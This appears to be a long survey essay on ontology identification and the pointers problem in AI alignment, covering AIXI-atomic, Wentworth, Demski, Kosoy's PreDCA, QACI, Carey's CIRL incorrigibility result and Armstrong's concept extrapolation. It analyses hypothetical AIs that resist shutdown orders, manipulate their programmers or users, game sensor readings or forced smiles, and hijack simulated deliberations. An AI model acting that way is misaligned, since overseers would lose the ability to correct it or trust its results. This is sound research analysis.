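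Suppose experiments have raised q to 0.999999. Plan A would make a billion tonnes of diamond if the universe is made of quarks and nothing if it is made of classical atoms. Plan B would make nothing if the universe is made of quarks and one tonne if it is made of classical atoms. The qk term is the same for both plans, so B's expected utility is higher by a millionth of a tonne. An agent that ruled out quarks would expect one tonne from B and none from A, so it would also choose B. The first agent has accurate beliefs about physics, but it makes the same choices as the second because its utility function doesn't distinguish between outcomes in a quark universe.

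An agent that assigns a default value of zero to unfamiliar universes bases all its decisions on the remote chance that the old physics was right. A designer might underestimate this risk and choose the default to make the agent cautious when its goal no longer applies.

### Rebinding and carbon-14

The designers wanted AIXI-atomic to learn about nuclei, conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and count those. Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem and says it has no candidate formula. This is slightly overstated, since de Blanc had already published one, though it is impractical for large models.

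Suppose the rebinding works and the agent now counts nuclei. Nearly all carbon nuclei have six or seven neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same chemical bonds as other carbon, though it is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. The old model had no neutrons, so the old goal doesn't determine whether carbon-14 diamonds count. More experiments wouldn't help, because the agent may already know every physical fact about carbon-14. The answer will depend on the new definition of carbon it adopts. De Blanc's method would probably match carbon-14 to carbon because the two behave similarly, but similar chemical behavior alone is not a reason to value them equally.

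Few people care how an agent classifies carbon-14, so Arbital compares it with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who cares about people may at first think of them as whole human beings, then learn that minds depend on brain regions and on abilities such as planning, empathy and language. Chimpanzees have some of these, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. A new definition of "person" in these terms will either include chimpanzees or not, so it determines how much they matter, even though it may look like a technical update.

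Arbital suggests that part of the problem could be solved without such judgments. One could first work out how an agent should rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only kind, and then how it should recognize unclear cases and refer them to people. If a machine has to settle the unclear cases itself, it needs information about human values. *Implications of automated ontology identification* examines where that information would come from if the machine learned only from a narrow set of examples.

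### Proposed ways to find the diamonds

Arbital sketches several approaches that designers could combine. The most basic is to keep AIXI-atomic's readable hypotheses but use a much more general format, such as a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a list of variables with rules for how the probability of each one's next value depends on the others. Such networks can describe a huge range of environments, and they show what causes what, so a goal could refer to the cause of certain pictures. The approach fails if the simplest network that fits our universe simulates some other program, because the diamonds would then be hidden in that program's data, much as they were for AIXI-atomic. The hope is that in a richer language, with objects and nested categories, the best hypothesis would already include diamond as a category, but Arbital offers no proof of this.

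Even in a readable model, something has to pick out the right category. Designers could write a description and have a program search for whatever fits it, repeating the search whenever the model changes. Arbital's sample description of a carbon atom is a thing made of six smaller things of one kind (electrons), near six of another (protons) and six of a third (neutrons). In a diamond, shared electrons connect each such atom to four others in a tetrahedral arrangement. The search fails if the designers guess wrongly about how the model represents carbon, or if a later theory has no separate protons to count.

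This description requires six neutrons, so it also excludes carbon-14, apparently by accident. Yudkowsky allows any number of neutrons. The requirement affects ordinary diamonds too, since about 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven. An atom counts only if it and its four neighbors are all carbon-12, so about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would not count. An agent that maximized diamond under this description would have a reason to break up natural diamonds and rebuild them from purified carbon.

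Another approach is to give the agent labeled pictures and define diamonds as the cause of the pictures labeled "diamond". But every label is the end of a long causal chain. In the example from Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a strawberry comes from a farm, one user puts it on a pedestal, and another user looks at it and classifies it. The cause of the label could be the strawberry, the decision to put it there or the second user's judgment. Varied examples rule out some candidates. Pictures of laboratory-made diamonds, for instance, rule out geological pressure as the label's meaning, but no set of examples can separate two causes that occur together in every example.

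The same ambiguity can spoil an experiment. *environmental goals* warns that if a sensor reading always matches the intended goal during a test, an agent may appear to have learned the goal when it has only learned to optimize the reading. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* proposes a stricter test, in which the agent can fool its own sensors or make fake objects, and passes only if it pursues the real thing anyway.

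A very advanced AI could face a more exotic problem, which Arbital calls Christiano's hack. The AI might predict that distant superintelligences will simulate many AIs with exactly the same data it has. It could then conclude that its data most probably comes from one of those simulations. Whoever ran the simulations could make the word "diamond" refer to anything they liked.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* develops a related method for finding an object in a model, which is to look for the reason some of the model's outputs are correlated. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a small pattern that moves across it. If two sensors tend to respond one after the other because gliders pass both, the part of the model that explains this correlation represents gliders. ARC chose this setting because it is simple, and expects the method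 to work equally well for finding a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory.

A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. Its goal could refer to diamond at the upper level, as a hard, sparkling material, and the model's links between levels would supply the details. These might be carbon atoms with four bonds at first, and later nuclei and electrons. When Arbital described this approach, nobody had proposed a way to assign probabilities to models with several levels, even with unlimited computing power. Arbital suggested starting with two levels and something as simple as a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. Even a full theory would leave some cases open, such as whether carbon-14 diamonds, which are also hard and sparkling, should count.

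If a search finds several candidates, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers which one they meant rather than pursue a weighted mixture. The agent would first have to identify its programmers, which may be the same problem again. If their future reply determines what counts as diamond, the agent could also raise its score by persuading them that graphite qualifies. To prevent this, the agent should treat the meaning of its goal as a fact about the past that it can discover but not change. How to build such an agent is an open problem. Queries look most workable for a limited system whose model changes slowly enough for people to inspect each update. For this reason, Arbital considers ontology identification one of the problems that designers are more likely to avoid in practice.

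### The objection from learned concepts

A commenter on the Arbital page thought the whole difficulty came only from writing goals by hand. If an agent has learned what a programmer is, it can use the same mechanism to relearn the concept under a new physical theory. More likely, its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to will change along with its beliefs about physics, and will even help it decide which physical theory to accept. People seem to work this way. Someone who learns about water from rivers and taps doesn't lose the concept when they hear about hydrogen and oxygen, and would reject a chemistry that implied there was no water.

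Six months later, the commenter still considered this a serious objection and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had arrived at it independently. The commenter thought diamond was so easy to define that people were tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world. Everyone agreed that this was a dead end for real goals, and it looked almost as clearly a dead end for diamonds. The commenter said that everyone at MIRI who discussed the matter switched to a subtler justification when pressed, but that nobody seemed to have published it.

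This is a convincing criticism of AIXI-atomic. No competent designer would prevent an agent from ever considering new physics, and Arbital itself gives the problem as one more reason not to write utility functions by hand. Pärnpuu argues that the problem doesn't depend on the architecture, because anyone who builds a system for a purpose wants it to keep serving that purpose as its model improves. But this only shows that the goal must survive a change of model, and the commenter claims that ordinary learning would ensure that it does.

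How much ordinary learning helps depends on how the agent's goal is connected to its concept of diamond. An agent might understand that diamonds are made of nuclei and electrons while its goal remains attached to an older internal signal, such as a detector for pictures of diamonds. Its concept would adapt to the new physics without changing what it pursues. An extreme case is the agent that has accurate beliefs about quarks but assigns the same utility to every quark universe. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem, but thought the diamond maximizer was a very strange way to study it. Researchers have since proposed training a neural network to value diamonds directly, without a written definition.

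## Values that depend on unobserved variables, and the people who hold them

Happiness has no short physical definition, unlike diamond. If someone wants her neighbour to be happy, an AI that is supposed to help her has to start from her own idea of happiness. It then has to connect her world model to its own, even if neither ever changes. The pointers problem, as Wentworth calls it, is to determine what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the latent variables that someone values.

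### A person as an ideal reasoner

*The Pointers Problem* replaces the human with an idealized agent that updates its beliefs by the laws of probability. Its world model is a causal graph, a network of variables X with arrows from causes to effects. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[u(X) | do(a)],

which is the utility it expects, according to its own model, if it intervenes and does a. The "do" matters because an intervention differs from an observation. A barometer needle that points to "fair" is evidence of good weather, but pushing the needle there is not.

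No real person could keep track of a variable for everything she cares about. Wentworth therefore has the agent store its model as a compact program and compute only the variables a question requires, just as a short program can define an infinite list and compute only the entries requested. The agent doesn't need to compute total utility to make a decision either. If utility is a sum over many people and a choice affects only one of them, the agent need only compare that person's term under each option, so it can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about him.

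Some of the latent variables in such a utility function will never be known. Wentworth imagines a customer paying someone to engrave names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the engraver left a name off, she might never find out, but she would still have wanted it there.

People seem to value the actual state of high-level things, such as people and trees, and not their own estimates of that state. The inputs to their values can't be complete physical states, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. But a high-level thing may exist only in someone's model, in which case it has no actual state. Wentworth's example of ghosts is the extreme case. An AI that adopts the model of someone who believes in ghosts will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but if the AI uses its own model, the believer's utility function may have nothing to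 apply to.

Wentworth thinks some concepts are unlike "ghost". Trees form a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different model would probably notice them. His later work on natural latents makes this idea precise.

Some readers rejected the premise that people care about more than their own estimates. One argued that he wants his friend to be truly happy, not just to look happy, only because he would eventually discover a pretence and be upset. That might explain his attitude to a friend, but not why anyone would care about the plaque.

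### Smiles and happiness

Suppose a woman's model assigns probability 0.5 to her neighbour being happy. He smiles with probability 0.9 if he is happy and 0.2 if he isn't, and she sees only whether he smiles. A smile raises the probability that he is happy to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. If he doesn't smile, it falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40) = 0.11.

An AI acting without her knowledge could force the neighbour to smile or give him real help that raises his chance of happiness to 0.7. After the help, he smiles with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, so her estimate averages 0.69 × 0.82 + 0.31 × 0.11 = 0.60. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical treatment that always works.

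| What the AI does | Chance he is happy | Chance he smiles | Her average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Forces a smile | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Gives real help | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Makes him certainly happy | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

An AI that maximizes her estimate of his happiness will force the smile even if it could make him happy for certain, because happy people sometimes don't smile. If it instead calculates E[u(X) | do(a)] in her model, with utility 1 when he is happy, the forced smile scores 0.5 and real help scores 0.7. The AI then makes the right choice, but it needs access to her variable for happiness, and her model has to cover the actions the AI might take.

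Wentworth describes the same failure on a larger scale. An AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is under way in a distant country. Few of the pictures show mass graves, and most of those come from news reports. People rank the worlds in those pictures low, but they don't notice the genocides that the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that people want mass graves kept out of the news.

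One remedy is to have people rank the AI's actions instead of pictures of the results. This would work for ideal reasoners with accurate models and unlimited computing power, but real people can't foresee everything an action will lead to, and their models may be wrong or unable to represent the action. Wentworth points out that even the idea of genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's world model.

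An AI also can't simply infer people's values from their behaviour. Nobody's choices have much effect on prisoners in North Korea, so those choices reveal little about how much anyone values the prisoners' happiness. A reader suggested looking at efforts such as donations and votes. Wentworth replied that if he can give a dollar to one of many people, his choice shows that he prefers that option to the others, but not how much he values each of the others.

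He also showed that behaviour can't separate a preference about latent variables from a preference about observations and actions. For any utility function u over latent variables, one can calculate the expected value of u given each combination of what the agent sees and does. An agent that maximizes this second function makes exactly the same choices as one that maximizes u. In the neighbour's case, the second function gives 0.82 to a smile and 0.11 to its absence when the woman has done nothing. It has no separate entry for a smile that an AI forced, so an AI that adopted it would value that smile at 0.82 too. Vanessa Kosoy's *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023* (2023), which sets out a research programme for a mathematical theory of agents, describes this conversion as the obvious way to give an agent values about things it can't observe. Kosoy finds it inadequate and wants a theory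 in which utility functions can refer to such things directly.

### Ghosts, ancestors and depression

Several readers thought the ghosts were harmless, because if there are none, an AI that tries to make them happy will waste some effort, as believers already do. Abram Demski, whose earlier essays on "pointers" gave Wentworth the name, responded with a harder case in his follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*. In his example, almost everyone in a society tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by appeal to those ghosts. Someone there then learns that ghosts don't exist. She might keep her values and drop the explanation. She might drop every value she had justified by ghosts and keep only pleasures such as beauty and dancing. Or she might try to work out which values she would have held anyway.

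An AI could perhaps predict which of these she would do. Demski argues that she might not trust her own reaction, and would want to think it over with help before anyone took it as her true values. A critic replied that such a mind is contrived, since most of a real person's motives, such as protecting her family, would survive the loss of a belief in ghosts. That is probably true of most modern people and ghosts, but it is an empirical claim about how a particular person's values are connected. Another commenter noted that even simple behaviour is hard to interpret, because people who light incense for ghosts may also do it to conform, or because they like incense. An AI whose world model contains no ghosts would decide whether to keep lighting the incense based on which of these motives it attributes to these people.

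Demski's other example, depression, involves nothing supernatural. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people couldn't grasp this second picture and wanted to eliminate depression, while an AI tracked the separate problems and had no variable for depression. The AI should not aim to convince people that depression is cured, which would repeat the mistake of the forced smile. It also should not fall back on the human model, because it would then fail to use what it knows about the separate problems.

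Wentworth would have the AI translate between the two models. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, and he doesn't want the AI to settle for the least bad one. He starts instead from what the people who want help could believe about the AI. They might trust its judgment of who is depressed more than their own, as they might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel Prize for work on depression. In their own model, they would then expect the AI's estimate to track the true value of the variable. Demski proposes that an AI should maximize people's values using models that those people would believe track what they care about well. The estimate has to match the truth as people conceive of it, not their current opinions, because otherwise the AI could succeed by fooling them.

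### Whose beliefs should the AI use?

Demski goes further, arguing that an AI should learn people's priors, their beliefs before they see the evidence, as well as their utility functions. From an ideal agent's point of view, the best helper acts on the agent's own prior. If the AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the agent has no reason to trust that belief, the AI may make plans that look terrible to the agent, even if it has a perfect copy of the agent's utility function.

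Demski argues that relying on the agent's beliefs does not hold back a machine with better ones when the agent has good reason to trust the machine, because the agent's prior will then lead it to accept what the machine finds. Suppose the woman sees her neighbour smile, but the AI has a brain scan that indicates he is unhappy. If she believes that such scans are right 95% of the time, whether or not he is smiling, the odds that he is happy fall from 4.5 to 4.5 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.24. Her own prior therefore lowers the probability that he is happy from 0.82 to about 0.19.

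Real people's beliefs are much worse than an ideal agent's, and a similar proposal Demski made in 2018 met strong resistance. He therefore means the prior that people would endorse on reflection, not one extracted from their brains or behaviour. This would also cover the ghosts, since people often lose concepts they cared about and form new ones, and an AI could learn which ways of doing this they approve of. Demski concludes that a general method for matching models does not need to be imposed from outside.

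Wentworth disagrees on the last point. He thinks a general method probably exists, if it can report an error when a concept has no counterpart instead of returning a wrong one. He expects few such errors in practice, but accepts that there is no obviously correct rule for handling them and that the best solution would need the kind of reflection Demski describes. Their views on ghosts are therefore close, and they differ mainly on how often people will need that reflection.

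### Understanding a concept and caring about it

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that language would solve much of the problem. He argued that a highly capable AI will know what people mean by English words, and even what a wiser version of them would want the words to mean, so people can find the variable that matches a concept by expressing the concept in English. The remaining problem, which he called the motivation problem, is how to make an AI care about a variable once it has been identified.

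Wentworth replied that even if the right variable exists somewhere inside the AI, its designers must know which one it is or have some other way to attach the training signal to it. Suppose they train an AI to make a man press a button as often as possible, and he promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may understand exactly what he wants and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until after he has pressed the button.

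Ngo objected that this makes the pointer depend on the listener. An alien that obeys every command it understands needs only a precise sentence, while other aliens might need rewards, brain surgery or thousands of years of selective breeding. Wentworth agreed that the methods differ but said each has to pick out the intended thing and nothing else. For instance, the command must cover everything the alien wouldn't guess, and the surgeon must find the right neurons.

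Ngo's distinction still seems useful, because the examples fail for different reasons. The AI that forces a smile may know that the neighbour's chance of happiness is still 0.5, so better understanding wouldn't change what it does. In the ghost example, an AI could be fully willing to help and still not know what would count as helping. A later commenter, writing after the release of GPT-4, thought that language models had largely settled the matter, since a robot that runs on one can pass the butter without a mathematical definition of butter. This supports Ngo about everyday concepts, but it is weaker evidence about concepts as different from butter as ghosts.

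### Rewards fixed on a loose model

Kosoy reviewed Wentworth's essay and noted how close it is to de Blanc's paper. She thought the essay left out the fact that the user is still learning. The user has a prior over many models rather than one fixed model, and someone has to specify how his utility function applies to each of them.

Her answer is to define the reward on a deliberately vague model that never changes. This model has a set of states and a reward for each, but it gives only a range of probabilities for what happens next. Every hypothesis in the prior must refine the vague model. Each hypothesis has more detailed states and a translation map φ from each of them to a state of the vague model, and its probabilities must stay within the allowed ranges. Rewards carry over through φ as in de Blanc's method, but the agent never has to search for φ, because every hypothesis includes one.

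In the neighbour example, the vague model might have two states, happy and unhappy, and put the probability that help makes an unhappy man happy anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. One refinement divides "unhappy" into "lonely" and "ill", with success rates of 0.8 and 0.4. The agent can learn that this refinement is true, and it will always know what the reward is. But no evidence can make it consider a refinement in which help makes an ill man happy with probability 0.1. The ranges must therefore be wide enough to include the truth, or the agent will have the same trouble as AIXI-atomic. Kosoy adds that hypotheses with identical predictions may have different translation maps, and it isn't clear what an agent can be sure of learning in that case. Also, if the vague model includes ghosts, every hypothesis must contain something that counts as a ghost.

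Like Demski, Kosoy wants the AI to share the user's prior as well as the user's utility function, since the user would otherwise have no reason to run it. But an observer can infer someone's utility function and prior from their behaviour only if they act nearly optimally given both. If the user does act this way, an AI with the same utility function and prior seems unable to do better.

Her solution is that the AI has different sensors and means of action. In the example above, the brain scan moves the estimate to 0.19 without changing the prior. But people expect an AI to be cleverer as well as better equipped. Kosoy treats cleverness as equipment too, by including a programmable computer among the things the AI can use and observe. The AI then learns the results of calculations the same way it learns sensor readings.

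### Which people?

Demski and Kosoy both rely on a particular person's beliefs, so the AI has to find that person in its own model. Arbital's agent would likewise have to identify its programmers before it could ask them anything. A reader proposed calculating what all the relevant moral agents want, and Wentworth answered that finding those agents is another instance of the problem.

People can also change, and an AI may cause the change, much as Arbital's agent could persuade its programmers that graphite counts as diamond. Demski considers an AI that only ever helps the person as she is now, so it gains nothing by changing her later self. Its goal then changes whenever hers does. The AI could instead serve the person as she was just before it was switched on. That goal is stable, but the AI might prevent her later self from shutting it down if her earlier self would have approved.

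Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of having an AI plan with a model that leaves out the routes by which it could manipulate someone. It's unclear how to tell these routes from ordinary conversation. The altered model may also be badly wrong. Suppose the AI must not manipulate Sally, and she and Ben hear the same message and would react the same way. The AI plans as if the message will persuade Ben but not Sally, so its plan may make no sense in the real world.

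Defining an AI's goal through an idealized person doesn't avoid the difficulty either. If the goal is whatever an imaginary society would decide after long reflection, that society might simulate the real world to understand what it is deciding about. The simulation would contain a copy of the AI, which could try to take over the society's deliberations and choose an easy goal.

### When a shutdown order fails to correct the mistake

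If an AI has the wrong idea of its goal or of its users, people might still hope to switch it off. In an assistance game, an AI tries to maximize a human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is, and treats her instructions as evidence about it. An order to shut down suggests that continuing would be bad, so the AI has a reason to obey. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that this reason can vanish if the AI's reward function contains an error.

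In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows the value of θ, but the AI does not. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has written a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty AI then believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it will take that action whatever the human says about θ. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 the true result is −50, an expected loss of 2.5. The other cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the game isn't worth playing, whatever policy the human follows. A shutdown button doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey it.

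If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey the button, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the AI ignores her. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. The benefit disappears if the AI can avoid the state in which the button works. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on the correctness of the whole prior and reward function.

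Carey's example concerns a wrong reward function, not a wrong human. The rules of such games fix who the human is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for instance, models shutdown by adding a command to the message the human sends the robot. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should, and one is that the agent knows what the human has observed. An AI that had picked out the wrong person would presumably fail this condition. It could also be as unresponsive to orders as the AI in Carey's example, because an order from its real operator would give it no evidence about what the supposed operator wants.

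### Formal definitions of the user

Kosoy's PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance, is an attempt to define the user mathematically. The AI's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, with the AI as one part of it, and also describe what programs would output. The AI decides that a program is running somewhere if the world would look different had the program's output been different.

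It then looks for programs that behave like agents. For a program and a possible utility function U, it calculates

g = −log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well on U),

and subtracts the number of bits needed to describe U. Suppose someone sorts ten pieces of fruit, taking the red ones and leaving the rest. Only one in 2¹⁰ random policies would do as well at "take only the red ones", so g is 10. If that goal needs 4 bits to write down, it scores 6. The goal "make exactly these ten choices" also has a g of 10, but needs about 10 bits and scores 0.

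A commenter doubted that this would work for a whole human life. If a person makes more choices than the number of bits needed to describe her brain, "do exactly what this brain would do" gets a high score after all, and may outscore the goals she pursues imperfectly. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had argued that behaviour alone essentially can't reveal a utility function, but *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023* rejects that conclusion.

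Among the agents it finds, the AI looks for its precursors, those that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. Any human who ever lived might qualify, so Kosoy adds a test of closeness. The user is the agent from whom information travels to the AI and back most quickly. Kosoy argues that a distant superintelligence simulating the scene can't be closer than the user by this measure, because the simulation has to compute the user's responses to the AI. In a later version, the AI discards any hypothesis with no sufficiently close agent or with more than one. This avoids a choice between two equally close copies of the user, but taken literally, it would also rule out the real world if two people sat at the keyboard.

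PreDCA deals with altered humans by using only what the user did before the AI existed. The AI would have to reconstruct that past from whatever traces remain, and one reader worried that this evidence could be lost or forged. Kosoy lists inherent incorrigibility as a weakness. Once the AI is confident it has identified its users, it will defer to them only as far as their inferred utility function requires. If it has identified the wrong users, the real ones are in the position of Carey's human. Kosoy also had no concrete plan for the classifier meant to separate humans from hostile precursors. The protocol, which she has since renamed Physicalist Superimitation, is still a hypothesis about what a finished theory would allow.

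Tamsin Leake of the research group Orthogonal found it hard to predict whether PreDCA's mathematics would capture the right part of a user's mind. Her alternative, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), identifies data instead of a person. A person receives a file containing a question and later produces a file containing an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question. QACI treats the human as whatever in the world turns the first file into the second.

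The AI must still find the two files in a model of the universe. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* defines a function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else, so that one can replace the data and extract the corresponding piece from another world. In most worlds this would return garbage, but the hope is that the cases that work will outweigh the noise. Leake and Persson later wrote out the mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* and believed they had most of the critical details. Leake had earlier left open how closely the AI's prior must match our universe for anyone to find the files, and wondered whether to count only worlds that contain a copy of Wikipedia.

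## Model splintering and concept extrapolation

PreDCA and QACI are both attempts to define a goal so exactly that it would hold in any universe the AI might be in. In 2020 Armstrong made a more modest proposal, to study how a goal should change in the step from one imperfect model to the next. He used the term "model splintering" for a change of model after which a concept or reward has no single natural extension. His remedy, which he called "concept extrapolation", is to extend a concept or goal defined in one setting to a more general one.

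Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use death as an example of a concept that has had to be revised. Before the 20th century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay always went with it. Surgeons then learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it, and the patient could be walking the next day. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest the surgeons. Most people now define death by the state of the brain, and a technique for repairing dead brains would require another revision.

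### Why study the step and not the ideal

In much theoretical work, researchers start from an ideal reasoner such as AIXI and ask how closely a real system can approximate it. Armstrong thought this approach fails for values because there is no ideal to approximate. Nobody has written down a complete moral system that a machine could use, or an algorithm that would find one. People start with rules of thumb, extend them to new cases, and can often tell a better extension from a worse one.

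An ideal can also be broader than necessary. A morality for every possible universe is harder to find than one for ours, and a factory robot only has to deal with the odd objects that reach it. An ideal is too narrow if it leaves out something that turns out to be possible, such as time travel.

His last reason is that an agent that compares its old model with its new one could detect when its goal has become ambiguous, which is a good time to slow down or ask someone. AIXI, by contrast, treats the move from classical to quantum physics as an update like any other.

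### Refinement and refactoring

In Armstrong's formalism, a model M consists of a set of features F, a set of environments E and a probability distribution Q. For an ideal gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. The environments are the combinations of values for which the model is meant to work, and Q predicts some features from others using the ideal gas law.

A better model M\* has its own features, environments and probabilities. It might add the volume that the molecules themselves take up, which varies from gas to gas. M\* is a refinement of M if there is a map q from some part of the new environments, E\*₀, to the old ones, and two conditions hold. The map must be surjective, meaning that every old environment has at least one new counterpart. And when one uses M\* to answer questions posed in the old terms, with

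Q\*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q\*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)),

the answers must be at least as good as Q's, by some standard of accuracy and simplicity. Here E₁ and E₂ are sets of old environments, and q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of new environments that q sends into E₁. For gases, q simply forgets the extra feature, so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen both become a litre of gas.

The map q does the same job as de Blanc's φ, but it involves no probabilities and it may leave some new environments without any translation. If R is a reward on the old model, a refactoring of R is a reward R\* on the new one that agrees with it wherever q applies:

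R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*)) for every e\* in E\*₀.

The refinement splinters R if there is no unique natural refactoring.

Armstrong illustrates this with a sorting task borrowed from Yudkowsky. During training, every object in a factory is either a red cube or a blue egg. The machine's model records only colour, and its reward is the number of red objects. Then the machine starts to record shape too. As long as every red object is still a cube, nothing goes wrong, because counting red objects and counting cubes give the same total. If red eggs and blue cubes arrive, q does not apply, because the training model covered no environment that contained them, and all of the following rewards are refactorings of the old one.

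| Reward in the new model | Red cube | Blue egg | Red egg | Blue cube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count red objects | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Count cubes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half of each count | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Twice the red count, minus the cubes | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Any weights for colour and shape that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. That includes the weights in the last row, but a machine that used them would destroy blue cubes if it could.

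The order of events also matters. Suppose the machine meets the mixed objects while it still records only colour. It will go on counting red objects, and when it later adds shape, that reward has an obvious refactoring. Each step looks harmless, but a direct comparison between the final model and the training model would have shown that shape fitted just as well as colour. Going one step at a time is limited in this way, since it can hide a choice between colour and shape that nobody made. Armstrong therefore recommends checking each new model against the one from training.

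### What counts as natural

Without the word "natural", the definition would apply to almost any change. If a factory with a billion ordinary red cubes gets one more, the old reward could extend to all red objects, or to all red objects except the new one, and both versions agree on every earlier environment. Philosophers call this the problem of "grue", an invented colour word that means green up to some date and blue afterwards.

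Armstrong excludes such cases by requiring a natural refactoring to be simple in terms of the model's features. But simplicity depends on which features the model has. He notes that it makes a big difference whether a feature is temperature or the difference from a standard temperature. Someone also has to set the definition's tolerance for small disagreements. And the simplest extension is sometimes wrong. One reader imagined that the factory's manager keeps one cube and one egg in a display case for visitors. The sorting machine should leave those two alone, but a preference for simplicity rules out this kind of exception.

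Daniel Filan pressed Armstrong on this in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Filan wants a high bank balance, but this goal could be extended so that he wants a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. The blockchain gets longer almost every day, so new environments of this kind arrive constantly. Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless the person's behaviour hints at them. He accepted that it takes human judgment to tell an irrelevant change, such as a longer blockchain, from a relevant one, such as everyone losing consciousness.

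So the formalism shows where a choice arises but doesn't determine which option to take. Armstrong told Filan that the framework can describe any change of ontology, that it is easy to build toy cases in which extrapolation succeeds or fails, and that the framework might be useful only as an aid to thought. In his slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, he lists "easy universality" among its weaknesses.

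New data can help narrow down the ways a program might extend a concept. In an example Armstrong gave in the AXRP interview, each training image shows one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could classify the images equally well by any single curve of either digit. The distinction between top and bottom becomes important if the program then receives unlabelled images with a zero above a one, while images whose left and right halves don't match make a different distinction important. The program therefore needs to consider only the extensions that would classify the data it encounters differently.

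### Asking or compromising

In Armstrong's procedure, the AI generates several candidate extensions of its goal, then either asks people which one they meant or acts in a way that is acceptable under all of them. Suppose the AI was trained on videos of happy people. One candidate reward, R₁, counts happy people, and another, R₂, counts videos of happy people.

To compromise, the AI could maximize log R₁ + log R₂. Say it has one unit of resources, spends x on people and 1 − x on videos, and gets reward in proportion. It then maximizes

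log x + log(1 − x).

The slope, 1/x − 1/(1 − x), is zero at x = ½, so each candidate gets half. The split stays the same if the AI can make a thousand times as many videos with the same resources, because log(1000(1 − x)) is log(1 − x) plus a constant. Under a plain sum, R₁ + R₂, the AI would then put everything into videos, even though they are the wrong goal.

Even with this protection, half of the resources go to videos that nobody wants, and the split depends on how the AI counts candidates. Happy people get only a tenth if the AI lists nine kinds of video separately, and nothing if "happy people" isn't on the list. Armstrong expected "happy people" to be near the top of the list. The videos fit the training data best, but he thought an AI with a good model of the world should find it much easier to connect the data to real people than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He said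 he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

A compromise also fails when the candidate goals are opposed. If one rewards the fraction of people who are happy and the other rewards the fraction who suffer, the same calculation leaves half of the people suffering. Armstrong acknowledged that goals like these don't combine, and described the conservative mixture as "more a placeholder than a full method".

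Asking people avoids these drawbacks when the question is easy to ask, as when a program can show someone two pictures. One reader, who otherwise liked the approach, could not see how to write code that asks about an abstract concept deep inside an advanced AI's model. The AI could work out how to ask, but only if it already had the goal of learning what people meant, and then the question would no longer be an independent safeguard. Feedback also can't settle cases where people have no answer. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people hold but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are undefined, and more questions help only with the first kind.

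Neither stage helps with features that never varied in training and that nobody thought to ask about. If every demonstration shows a yellow taxi delivering a living passenger, nothing in the data would lead a program to value the passenger's survival above the yellow paint. Armstrong suggested adding a reward for keeping the world statistically similar to the training data, for instance log Q(e) for an environment e. Taken literally, this would penalize even the passage of time, so human designers would again have to list the features that are free to change.

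### The coin at the end of the level

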